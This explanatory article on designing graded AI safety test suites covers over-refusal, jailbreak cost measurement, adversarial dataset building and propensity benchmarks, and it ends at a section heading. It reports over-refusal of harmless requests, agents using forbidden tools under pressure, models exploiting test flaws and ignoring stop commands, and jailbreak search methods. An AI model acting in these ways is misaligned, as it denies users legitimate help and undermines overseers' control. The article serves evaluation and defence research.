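# Graded safety test suites for AI models: building them, calibrating their difficulty and keeping them informative as models change

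## What is a graded safety test suite?

A graded safety test suite is a set of tests, ordered from easy to hard, that measures how safely an AI model behaves, how well its safeguards hold, or whether it can do something dangerous. AI companies run them before releasing a model, government institutes run them on models from several companies, and academic groups publish them for others to use. Most current suites test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

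Grading tests by difficulty helps evaluators find out which models are safer. They learn little if the tests are so easy that every decent model passes, or so hard that they all fail. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking that the difficulty range suits the purpose, because tests at either extreme are no use for comparing models.

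### An example with 300 prompts

Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot handles requests that could hurt people. Its safety team writes 300 prompts and sorts them into three groups of 100. In the easy group, the user asks bluntly. In the middle group, the user gives a respectable reason, such as research for a novel. In the hard group, the request is buried in a long, mostly innocent task, and the model has to notice it. Half the prompts in each group are harmful, and the other half only look harmful. For example, the model should refuse to help a user who wants to poison a neighbour's dog, but it should answer a dog owner who asks which garden plants are poisonous.

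Each prompt, together with its rule for scoring the response, is an *item*. In other suites, an item can be a whole conversation or a task that takes an AI agent hours. The *judge* applies the rule, and can be a person, a simple program or, quite often, another language model. The groups of 100 are *tiers*. A tier reflects the designers' opinion of how hard its items are, which can be wrong. The *pass rate* is the share of items on which the model gives the response that the suite rewards.

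The team runs the suite on the version of the model that the company released in March, and again on the June version.

| Tier | March: harmful refused | March: harmless answered | June: harmful refused | June: harmless answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Middle | 42 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Hard | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
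| All | 117 of 150 | 141 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 121 of 150 |

Both versions pass 258 of 300 items (86%), so the pass rate doesn't show that the June version refuses 20 more harmful requests and 20 more harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*. Similar trade-offs happen in real products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that on cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refuses more.

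A suite's results also depend on exactly what the team tested. Users usually interact with a *deployed system* rather than the model alone. This system includes the model, its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to it), filters, routing and serving software. The company may change any of these after release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but a safety suite consists largely of the queries that trigger them. A team that ran one on the public product could therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8 for much of the test.

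### Behaviour, safeguards and dangerous capability

The 300 prompts test *behaviour*, meaning whether the model does the right thing when a user asks for something. Evaluators also use the term "propensity" for how likely a model is to act in a certain way.

In a *safeguard* test, an opponent tries to get a forbidden response out of the system, and the tester records how often the attempts succeed (the *break rate*) or how much work they take. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compares the work needed to break two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the newer one's. The experts broke both, so a yes-or-no result would have missed the roughly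 fortyfold increase in time. Safeguard tests overlap with behaviour tests. The international network's guide, for instance, counts automated refusal tests as a form of safeguard testing.

A *dangerous-capability* test checks whether a model can do the harmful thing at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a test of whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm. The paper recommends tests that capture gradual improvement, for example through milestones within a task, over a simple pass or fail. AISI grades its hacking tests in four levels, from novice to expert, based on the skill and experience a human would need. In late 2023, models completed under 9% of the apprentice-level tasks. Two years later the best completed about half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could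 complete an expert-level task. Progress has sped up since. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete from 8 months to 4.7, and that two newer models then exceeded that trend too.

So the meaning of a rising score depends on the kind of test. It is an improvement if the June version refuses more requests for help with poisoning or withstands attack for longer, provided it doesn't also refuse more harmless requests. But completing more hacking tasks is a warning sign, because an attack that gets past the safeguards can now do more damage. More capable models are also not necessarily better protected. AISI plotted models' scores on a hard science exam against their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship, with differences in exam scores accounting for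 about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in *FUSE*, which tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse using one protocol. Models with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent attacker. When the more resistant models did comply, the content they produced was no less usable. Averaging such results into one safety score would discard most of the information a reader needs. Anthropic used its results on Claude Fable 5.1's hacking ability to decide how strict the model's filters should be. Because that ability had grown, the company chose a wider margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses.

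A low capability score can mean that a model declined to attempt a task, such as hacking, rather than that it could not do it. This is why the network's guide tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

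### Why refusal tests need harmless requests

If the safety team had written only the 150 harmful prompts, a model that refused every request would pass all of them. With the 150 harmless prompts included, the same model would pass 150 of 300.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied tests that present harmful requests in disguised text. They also applied the same disguises to harmless requests on the same themes, which such tests usually omit. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and 99% of the disguised harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% and 30%. Llama looks slightly safer if only the harmful requests are counted, but it had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds. On plain text, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones.

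Zhang and colleagues summarise this with the *harm gap*, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. For Llama it fell from 0.82 on plain text to zero under the disguise. The harm gap also showed a change that the usual score did not. Over successive stages of one model family's safety training, refusal of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. All the models were small, and the size of the effect depends on the combination of model and disguise. With a second disguise, Llama kept a gap of 0.18.

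The harm gap is also the same for the invented company's March and June versions, at 0.72. In a suite with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a gap of *g* always gives a pass rate of (1 + *g*)/2, so both versions score 86%. The only way to show how they differ is to report both refusal rates, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. There is good evidence that neither rate predicts the other. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

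The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, slightly less than the two open-weight models it was compared with. But Beam had been less willing to help with harmless requests close to harmful subjects, which the ordinary prompts did not reveal. *XSTest* (2023), an earlier test suite, had already shown that refusals can be concentrated in particular subjects. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the suite's safe prompts overall, but 52% of those about the privacy of fictional people.

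A suite made up mostly of legitimate requests also needs control prompts that a model should refuse. Without them, a model that never refuses would look ideal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, therefore includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

### Why a score is not a probability of harm

An ordinary AI benchmark is a shared set of problems with a metric, and a higher score means a more able model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and argue that they differ from ordinary benchmarks in two ways. First, they are normative, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. GPT-5 writes and reasons far better than GPT-2 but may still count as less safe, because it can produce dangerous material that GPT-2 could not. Second, they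 are sociotechnical, because whether a capability hurts anyone depends on who uses it and for what. For example, the knowledge a model uses to tutor a chemistry student could also help someone poison people.

By Yu and colleagues' count, 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, and some present that rate as a probability of unsafe behaviour. (They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.) The March version refused 78% of the harmful prompts, but this doesn't mean that harm has a 22% chance of occurring, or that 22% of harmful requests from real users get through, because the team chose the prompts and picked a third of them to be hard. Yu and colleagues recommend the more accurate term "observed frequency".

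They also calculated how much the difference can matter. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, so the two risks look about equal when judged by refusal rate alone. But sexual content makes up 5.93% of user requests in WildChat, while violence and extremism make up 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by how often the request occurs gives about 11,500 failures per million queries for sexual content and 1,200 for violence and extremism. WildChat is not a representative sample of users, but a tenfold difference would probably remain even after a large correction.

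Even that calculation leaves out how severe the harm is and how many people use the system. In a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because many more teenagers use it.

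### Ranking, detecting change and checking a threshold

People use safety suites for three different purposes. A buyer or regulator wants to *rank* different models. A developer wants to *detect a change* between two versions of one model. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release wants to know whether it has *crossed a risk threshold*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows a school of measurement theory that treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On that view, a suite can be judged only against a stated purpose. The network's guide puts the purpose first for the same reason, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

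The easy tier of the 300-prompt suite works well as an alarm but doesn't help rank models. Both versions refuse all 50 of its harmful prompts, and every serious competitor very likely would too, so the items are *saturated*: they no longer separate one model from another. But if a September version refused only 41, the team would know that something had broken. Neither the easy tier nor the hard one could show whether the model is able to help build a weapon, since a refusal doesn't reveal what the model could have done.

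A threshold test can be just as lopsided in the other direction. Suppose every current model scores zero on 20 expert hacking tasks. The tasks cannot rank the models, but if the evaluators tried hard to get the best out of each one, the zeros are decent evidence that the threshold is still some way off. Developers need that distance because they cannot test continuously. The Google DeepMind paper describes the usual practice as setting a safety buffer, in months or computing power, and choosing a test result that should appear before the model gets within that buffer of the threshold.

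Jin and colleagues used a language model as a judge and had three experts score a sample of the same material. The judge ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were too high by 23.8 and 18.4 points respectively on a 100-point scale. They therefore used the judge to rank the twelve models but not to measure absolute risk.

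## What makes one safety test harder than another?

The invented company sorted its 300 prompts by how well each request hid its purpose. Other teams sort theirs by how many models fail them, how hard an expert thinks they are, or how much work an attacker has to do, and they all call the result "difficulty". An item can rank high on one of these scales and low on another.

| Meaning of difficulty | Unit | What fixes the scale | What happens when new models arrive |
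| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing models fail | Share of models | Which models took the test | The item's difficulty changes although the item hasn't |
| Experts assign a level | Level or tier | A rubric and the raters' judgement | Levels stay put, but may no longer match what models find hard |
| Breaking the safeguards takes effort | Dollars or hours | The attackers' skill and tools, prices, and the rule for success | No fixed ceiling, but testers run out of budget |
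| The hazard is subtle or the request ambiguous | None agreed; pairs of items that differ in one cue | The cue that the designers change | The difference shrinks if models stop relying on the cue |
| The interaction is long or the pressure high | Turns or pressure level | The designers' script | Models that never give in are off the top of the scale |
| A capability task takes people a long time | Minutes or hours | Timed work by skilled people | The scale stays put, but evaluators need longer tasks |

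### A grave request can be an easy test

The table leaves out severity, meaning how much harm a wrong response would cause, because a severe request isn't necessarily a difficult one.

A test can involve severe harm and still be easy for a model to pass. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in an advert for a flat, and halfway down the advert specifies couples without children, which is generally illegal in the United States. The harm is fairly mild, but a model could easily correct the grammar and miss the illegal condition. Almost any current model will refuse a user who asks how to make a nerve gas and release it on a train, though the harm would be far worse. If a team filled its hard tier by severity, it would include requests like this one, which almost all models pass.

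Some direct evidence suggests that subtle requests make a harder test than blatant ones, even when the stakes are similar. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, used two sets of 180 harmful requests about weapons and hacking. One set makes the harmful purpose plain, and the other asks for specific technical details without stating the purpose. The team put each request to four models ten times, without any attack, and counted a failure if the model helped even once. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the technical requests and none of the blatant ones. The other three models answered at most one request each. The team also avoided extreme worst-case scenarios when writing the technical set, partly because safeguards may detect those more easily.

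When the team asked Grok to label the 180 technical requests as harmful or harmless, it labelled 179 as harmful (a refusal to label also counted as harmful). So at least 14 of its 15 failures don't appear to come from an inability to recognise harm when asked.

A behaviour test can be hard because models can't see the hazard, or because they see it and help anyway, and these failures need different fixes. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) therefore sets four requirements for evaluations: a capability reference (which shows what the model can do), paired conditions, the same models throughout, and a shared approach to disclosing that the model is under evaluation. None of the 16 public evaluations it compares meets all four.

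Paired conditions are also the best available way to measure subtlety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents will use a tool they shouldn't, runs scenarios under two tool names, one that signals harm and one that sounds harmless. The increase in misuse under the harmless name shows how much the model relied on the name.

### Ranking items by which models fail

The simplest approach is to call an item hard if most models fail it. Item response theory (IRT) refines this by using a statistical model to estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of responses. Both measures of difficulty depend on which models are tested. If eight of ten models fail an item, its failure rate is 80%. If ten newer models are then added and all pass, the rate falls to 40%, although the item is unchanged.

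Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that defining an item's difficulty by models' failures is circular if the evaluator then uses that difficulty to explain the failures. They compare it to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips in a few tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, counts how many react, and concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the figure also depends on what was dipped in.

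Their alternative is to decide before testing which property of the situation should matter, and to place every item on a scale of that property. The evaluator then varies the property and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. They write this probability as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), where *v* is the behaviour, *π* the situation and *θ* the fixed features of the system. For a capability, the relevant part of *π* is what the task demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation. For a propensity, it is what encourages the behaviour, such as a user who will be disappointed by a refusal, or signs that nobody is watching.

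A difficulty scale based on a property of the test items doesn't change when a new model arrives. It also lets designers write new items at a chosen level, which they can't do from failure rates alone. But designers have to guess which property makes items harder, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which cues most strongly elicit behaviours such as deception.

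Early results suggest that it will be difficult to guess which features make a safety test harder. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of the situation across 11 test environments and measured unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Six features were strategic and six were not, and the two groups contributed about equally to explaining the models' behaviour. A difficulty scale built only from strategic incentives would therefore have missed much of what affected that behaviour. The researchers also found some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals. If that finding holds, items built on such conflicts could get harder for newer models while other items get easier, and no single difficulty ranking would fit both older and newer models.

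So it seems sensible to define levels in advance, as Voudouris and colleagues want, and then check them against model responses, because designers have no other way to find out if they guessed wrong about what is hard for models.

### Are named levels really levels of difficulty?

Expert levels have the advantage of existing before any model takes the test, but it is less clear how reliably raters can assign them. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for 28 tendencies, such as risk aversion and need for power, each on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. One language model wrote items for an intended range of levels, and a second rated each item from the rubric without seeing that range. The second model's ratings matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

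Each item was meant to separate two neighbouring levels, so a rating that is off by even one level can put the item at the wrong boundary. The ratings are probably good enough to sort items into three broad tiers, but not seven. The comparison also measured only how well two models agree about a rubric, not the tendencies of any AI system.

A test suite's named levels can also have little to do with difficulty. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 94 risks into three levels that it describes as progressive. The fundamental level covers familiar harmful content and some risks from autonomous agents. The extended level covers newer areas such as robots, scientific research and catastrophic risks, and the industrial level covers sectors such as finance and health care.

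If these were levels of difficulty, models should fail more often as they go up. Averaging the published scores for the 18 models that took both sets, without any attack, gives harmful responses on 1.9% of the fundamental content items and 2.7% of the industrial ones, which is hardly a step. The differences inside a level are far larger. Within the extended level, the average violation rate across 22 models is about 2% for environmental harm and 51% for dangerous instructions to robots. Within the fundamental level, models exploit flaws in a test less than 2% of the time, but violation rates on a set of items about overseeing difficult work run from 20% to 98%. (Those items come from a collection of very hard science questions, so some of the failures may just be missing knowledge.)

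The order of the models also changes from one risk to another. On a real difficulty scale, a model that passes the hard items should pass most of the easy ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest violation rate of the 22 models, 9%, on robot instructions, an "extended" risk, but a 100% violation rate on obeying human commands to stop, a "fundamental" risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate on robot instructions, 69%, but only 5% on commands to stop.

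The levels in *ForesightSafety Bench* are kinds of risk. Sorting items this way helps developers check that a suite hasn't left out an important area, but a good score on the fundamental level doesn't show that a model is ready for the extended one. Tong and colleagues had people screen their newly written items for difficulty, but they don't describe calibrating one level against another.

### Pressure, length and human time

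*PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) has a more promising kind of ladder, because its levels are steps in a single procedure. An agent starts with no pressure, then receives messages at 12 increasing levels, based on a table that scores the intensity of five components of pressure. Each level, including the one without pressure, lasts 12 turns, so a full run has up to 156 interactions. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or completes the top level, and the level at which it uses the tool can measure its resistance. The paper reports that models frequently chose high-risk tools under pressure.

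Because the levels come in a fixed order, a model that gives in at level 9 has also been through about a hundred turns, so the run can't separate the effect of pressure from that of length. Evaluators could check by running some agents for a hundred turns at low pressure, or by starting others at level 9. If a model resists all 12 levels, evaluators would need new messages to find out how much more pressure it can resist.

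Evaluators usually measure the difficulty of a capability test by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR, an evaluator, has used this measure to track AI progress over several years. The scale is stable because human working time doesn't change when a better model comes out. It is less useful for behaviour tests. A careful reader could find the problem in the landlord's advert within seconds, but that reveals little about whether a chatbot will mention it.

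### What it costs to break a model

Adding an attack to a test item doesn't always make it harder. Tong and colleagues ran their science items first without an attack and then wrapped in five widely known attack templates. The templates raised the rate of harmful responses from 24% to 55% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but lowered it from 25% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One likely explanation is that Claude recognised the templates as attacks and refused more readily. A test suite that ranked attacked items as harder than plain ones would therefore have the order right for DeepSeek but reversed for Claude.

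FAR.AI avoids this by measuring what it takes for an attack to succeed. For its leaderboard, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had assembled by hand. All four models faced the same attacks on the same requests, in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

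Each attack first had to work on 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the area's full set of 72 requests. Timm and colleagues call an attack that passes all three stages a universal jailbreak. The high threshold matters because an attacker with a long project needs a method that works repeatedly.

| Model | Reliable breaks from 1,000 random attacks | Reliable breaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost per break, random search |
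| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Claude and GPT ran the first stage at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini ran it at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that held. Three automated judges scored each response, which counted as a break only if it met all three thresholds. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this method wrongly reported a break 2.3% of the time and missed 23.6% of real breaks, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

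A pass rate can't go above 100%, but a cost scale can keep showing improvement. If a developer doubles the work needed to break its model, and then doubles it again, the cost can show both improvements. People who have to decide about risk can also picture what it means that anyone with $58 and a particular toolkit could break the model more easily than they can picture a 97% pass rate.

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one working attack, but the dollar figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. It is roughly the price of one attempt, times the attempts needed to check each candidate attack, times the number of candidates tried before one works. In their calculation, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough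 to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one fairly reliably.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a fifth of candidates survive the quick check and one in 50 really works. Each candidate gets 8 attempts, and those that survive get another 95, so checking a candidate takes 27 attempts on average. The expected cost of finding one that works is then 27 × 50 × $0.05, or about $68. (The full formula also raises the estimate when the working attacks are near-copies of each other.) If the provider halves its prices, the cost falls to $34 and the model looks half as secure, although its safeguards haven't changed.

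The rule for when to stop has an even larger effect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's cyber defences and calls cyber Grok's weakest area. This appears to be the total spent divided by the number of breaks found. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who checks quickly and stops at the first success, and $954 for one who skips the quick check. By both estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok broke. The ranking of the models stayed the same in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar figures or the ranking of areas within a model.

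The attacker's skill matters too. Random attacks broke Grok 6% of the time and Gemini 2%, while expert attacks broke Grok 77% of the time and Gemini 46%. Both kinds of search had high success rates in nearly the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more successfully. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would have to spend more. AISI instead measures difficulty in expert hours, which don't depend on API prices but depend even more on who the expert is. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* uses attack time in the same way and calls it a "pretty rough metric".

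The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT, the two models that held, needs the most care. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and Timm and colleagues convert that limit into dollars. If they had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, so it mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Claude and GPT get the same figure in every area, as do Grok and Gemini in biology, where they also held. Although the scale has no built-in ceiling, the testers' budget capped the figures, so the leaderboard can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger.

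FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it describes as particularly effective against the most robust targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says more generally that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and doesn't certify the models that meet it.

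### When too much caution is also a failure

All of these scales assume that more is better: more resistance, more refusals, more tasks completed. Over-refusal breaks that assumption. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for tendencies that can be too weak or too strong. Each item has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and a test-taker is likely to pass if its tendency *θ* lies between them:

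*P*(pass) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*)) / *σ*(*ar*)²

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharp the limits are, and *r* is half the distance between them. The division makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make *a* larger when the range is narrow, to keep the probability near one half at the limits.

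Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some paracetamol and asks how much is dangerous. A model can fail this test by refusing to answer, or by giving a number without telling the parent to call a poison line at once. If the acceptable range of caution is −1 to +1 and the basic sharpness is 1, a model at 0 always passes, a model at either limit passes 57% of the time, and a model at −2 or +2 passes 7% of the time. The models at −2 and +2 get the same score, but the first needs to be more cautious and the second less.

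An item like this can be difficult in two ways: its range may be narrow, or the range may be far from where a particular model is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the effect of width with a system that is biased towards red objects and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, the system can be much more biased and still choose correctly.

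The method was tested on six families of models, with prompts that pushed each model's tendencies up or down. The four tendencies were preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capability ratings together predicted success better than either did alone. These results are encouraging, but neither these four tendencies nor the 28 in the later battery include caution about harmful requests, so this work has not yet shown that the method can grade a refusal suite.

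A single scale of caution is still a useful way to think about a set of refusal tests. Most refusal items set only one limit on how cautious a model should be. A harmful request needs at least a certain amount of caution, and a harmless request that looks harmful needs at most a certain amount. The invented company's June version refused more requests of both kinds than the March version, so it looks as if it had moved up the scale.

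Models must also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though, and more of that ability really is better. If they differed only in caution, those that refuse more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship. A refusal suite therefore needs at least two scales, and its designers should calibrate the harmful and harmless items separately. Even when a harmless request is hard, in that most models wrongly refuse it, a model can pass just by being careless.

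## How are harder safety tests built?

If the invented company's next model refuses all 50 harmful prompts in the hard tier, the safety team will need harder prompts. That can happen soon. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

Most builders involve a model from the start, because otherwise they would only find out later whether models fail more often on prompts that seem harder. They ask people to keep writing prompts until a model fails, or they produce a large pool of prompts and keep the ones that models fail. Both methods make the test depend on which models were used, which can distort later comparisons.

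### Attack, retrain, repeat

Researchers first built harder safety tests for classifiers that sort messages into offensive and safe. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that it marked as safe but that would be unacceptable to someone they had just met online. Workers could earn five points and had two tries at each point. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process with the stronger version.

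| Round | What workers had to fool | Average score out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original classifier | 4.56 |
| 2 | Original and first retrained version | 2.56 |
| 3 | Original and second retrained version | 1.60 |
| 4, replies in a conversation | Original and third retrained version | 2.89 |

As the classifier improved, workers had to be more inventive. When a comparison group wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% of the messages contained profanity. Only 1.2% of the workers' messages did in round 3, when they relied more on negation. Messages from round 1 already used more figures of speech than the comparison group's.

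The score rose again in round 4 because workers could now make use of earlier messages in the conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. Three rounds of retraining on single messages had not prepared the classifier for messages that are harmful only in context.

Current chatbots can also be much easier to break over a whole conversation than with a single message. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the break rate rose from 2.7% with one message to 24.7% with a conversation for GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Amazon's Nova Lite was 35 percentage points less likely to break in a conversation, so a team can't assume that extra turns make an item harder.

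Retraining made Dinan and colleagues' classifier better at catching attacks but also caused more false alarms. When the original version flagged a Wikipedia comment as offensive, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the third retrained version. All the messages workers contributed were offensive, which probably pushed the classifier towards flagging too much. Such over-flagging is the classifier's equivalent of over-refusal, and it is a reason to collect hard harmless items as well as hard harmful ones.

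The rounds also make misleading test sets if the classifiers that helped to build them are then ranked on them. On the messages from round 3, the first retrained version scored 32 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The second version did better than the first on round 1's messages, but it was bound to score zero on round 3, which consists entirely of messages that had fooled it.

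### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public platform for four language tasks. In each round, people try to write examples that the current models get wrong, and other people check that the mistake is the model's and not the writer's. On one task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, models that scored over 90% on older tests scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

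The platform's hate-speech task is the closest to a safety suite. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran it with 20 trained annotators, who together wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds.

| Round | Entries that fooled the current model | Best score of any round's model on these entries | Agreement between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.7% | 92 | Not given |
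| 2 | 34.3% | 78 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 77 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 76 | 0.52 |

(The best score is again a form of F1, and agreement of 1 would be perfect.)

The error rate stopped falling after round 3, but the annotators were also getting better and entering harder material. On a separate, fixed set of tests, accuracy rose from 60% for the first round's model to 95% for the last round's. The rate at which human attackers break a model always depends on both the model's strength and the attackers' skill, so it can stay flat while both improve.

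From round 2 onwards, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. This produced matched pairs, so a model couldn't pass by reacting to a single word. Vidgen and colleagues also banned templates, because some annotators had found a sentence that worked and were resubmitting it with different groups filled in. When the researchers held back some annotators' entries from training, the model did much worse on them, so it had partly learned the habits of particular writers. About half of each final test set therefore came from people whose entries were not in the training data.

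*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises good objections to building tests this way: the items depend on the model under attack, a large number of them may give rare cases too much weight, and annotators may concentrate on a few of the model's weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues accept most of this. They suggest putting several models with different designs in the loop, mixing in naturally occurring examples, and testing new models on every earlier round as well as the latest. They also concede that the items may not suit future models. The method is also more expensive. A checked example from adversarial rounds cost about $1.00, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two ordinary datasets.

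### Generating items from a seed

A cheaper option is to have a language model write the items. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, did this for over-refusal. The existing test of harmless requests, *XSTest*, had 250 of them, all written by hand, and Llama-3-70b could already answer nearly all of them properly. Cui and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. An open-weight model with few safety restrictions writes 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
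2. The same model rewrites each seed as five prompts that should sound harmful but be harmless. In one of the examples it works from, a question about breaking into a house becomes one from somebody who has lost their own keys.
3. Three other models vote on whether each new prompt is safe. If they reject it, a model without safety training answers it and they judge the answer instead, which rescues prompts that merely contain an alarming word.

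This produced 80,000 prompts. Many share a topic or structure, so they provide less information than 80,000 independent prompts would, but writing that many by hand would be impractical.

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom apply the same idea to longer interactions. With Petri, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and a judge model scores the transcript. With Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and models invent the scenarios, play them out and score them.

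These tools can produce a new test quickly, but its difficulty is harder to determine. The auditor adapts to what the tested model does, so two models that start from the same seed can have quite different conversations. Bloom normally generates new scenarios on every run. A team that wants to compare a model's March and June versions therefore has to save and reuse the scenarios, or run so many that the differences average out. It also has to keep the auditor the same, since a more skilful one makes every item harder.

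### Keeping only the items that models fail

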